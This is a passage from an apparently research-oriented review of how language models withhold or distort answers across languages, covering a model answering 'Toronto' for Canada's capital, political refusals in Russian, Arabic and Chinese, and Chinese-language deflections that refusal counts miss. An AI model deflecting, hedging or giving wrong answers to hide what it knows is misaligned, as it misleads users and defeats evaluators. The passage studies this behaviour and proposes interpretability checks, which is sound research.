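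Casademunt and colleagues attribute Qwen's failure here to training that discourages the right answer. The model that answered "Toronto" when asked for Canada's capital lost the right answer without having been trained to hide it.

The evidence is mixed on whether such withholding depends on the prompt language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Naseh et al. found DeepSeek-R1's political censorship persists across languages. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured refusals to answer questions about political figures. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, but Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese. In some of the apparent refusals, the model said it didn't know the person, so weak knowledge in a language can look like censorship.

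*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models tended to refuse political requests openly in English but more often deflected in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels or giving a heavily qualified answer. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counted only open refusals would therefore make the models look more willing to help in Chinese than they were.

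The late-output account could explain this pattern better than it explains the differences in assistant directions. A model might make the same decision not to help in both languages but express it as a refusal in English and a deflection in Chinese. Or the Chinese prompt might change the decision itself, so that the model gives partial help where it would have given none in English.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) may already offer a way to investigate this. It identifies a feature in Qwen3 that it associates with Chinese government positions, and its sample test questions are in English. If the feature were equally active for the Chinese and English versions of a question before the reply began, a difference in wording would be a more plausible explanation. If it were much more active for the Chinese version, the prompt's language would have changed the model's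 internal state before it answered.
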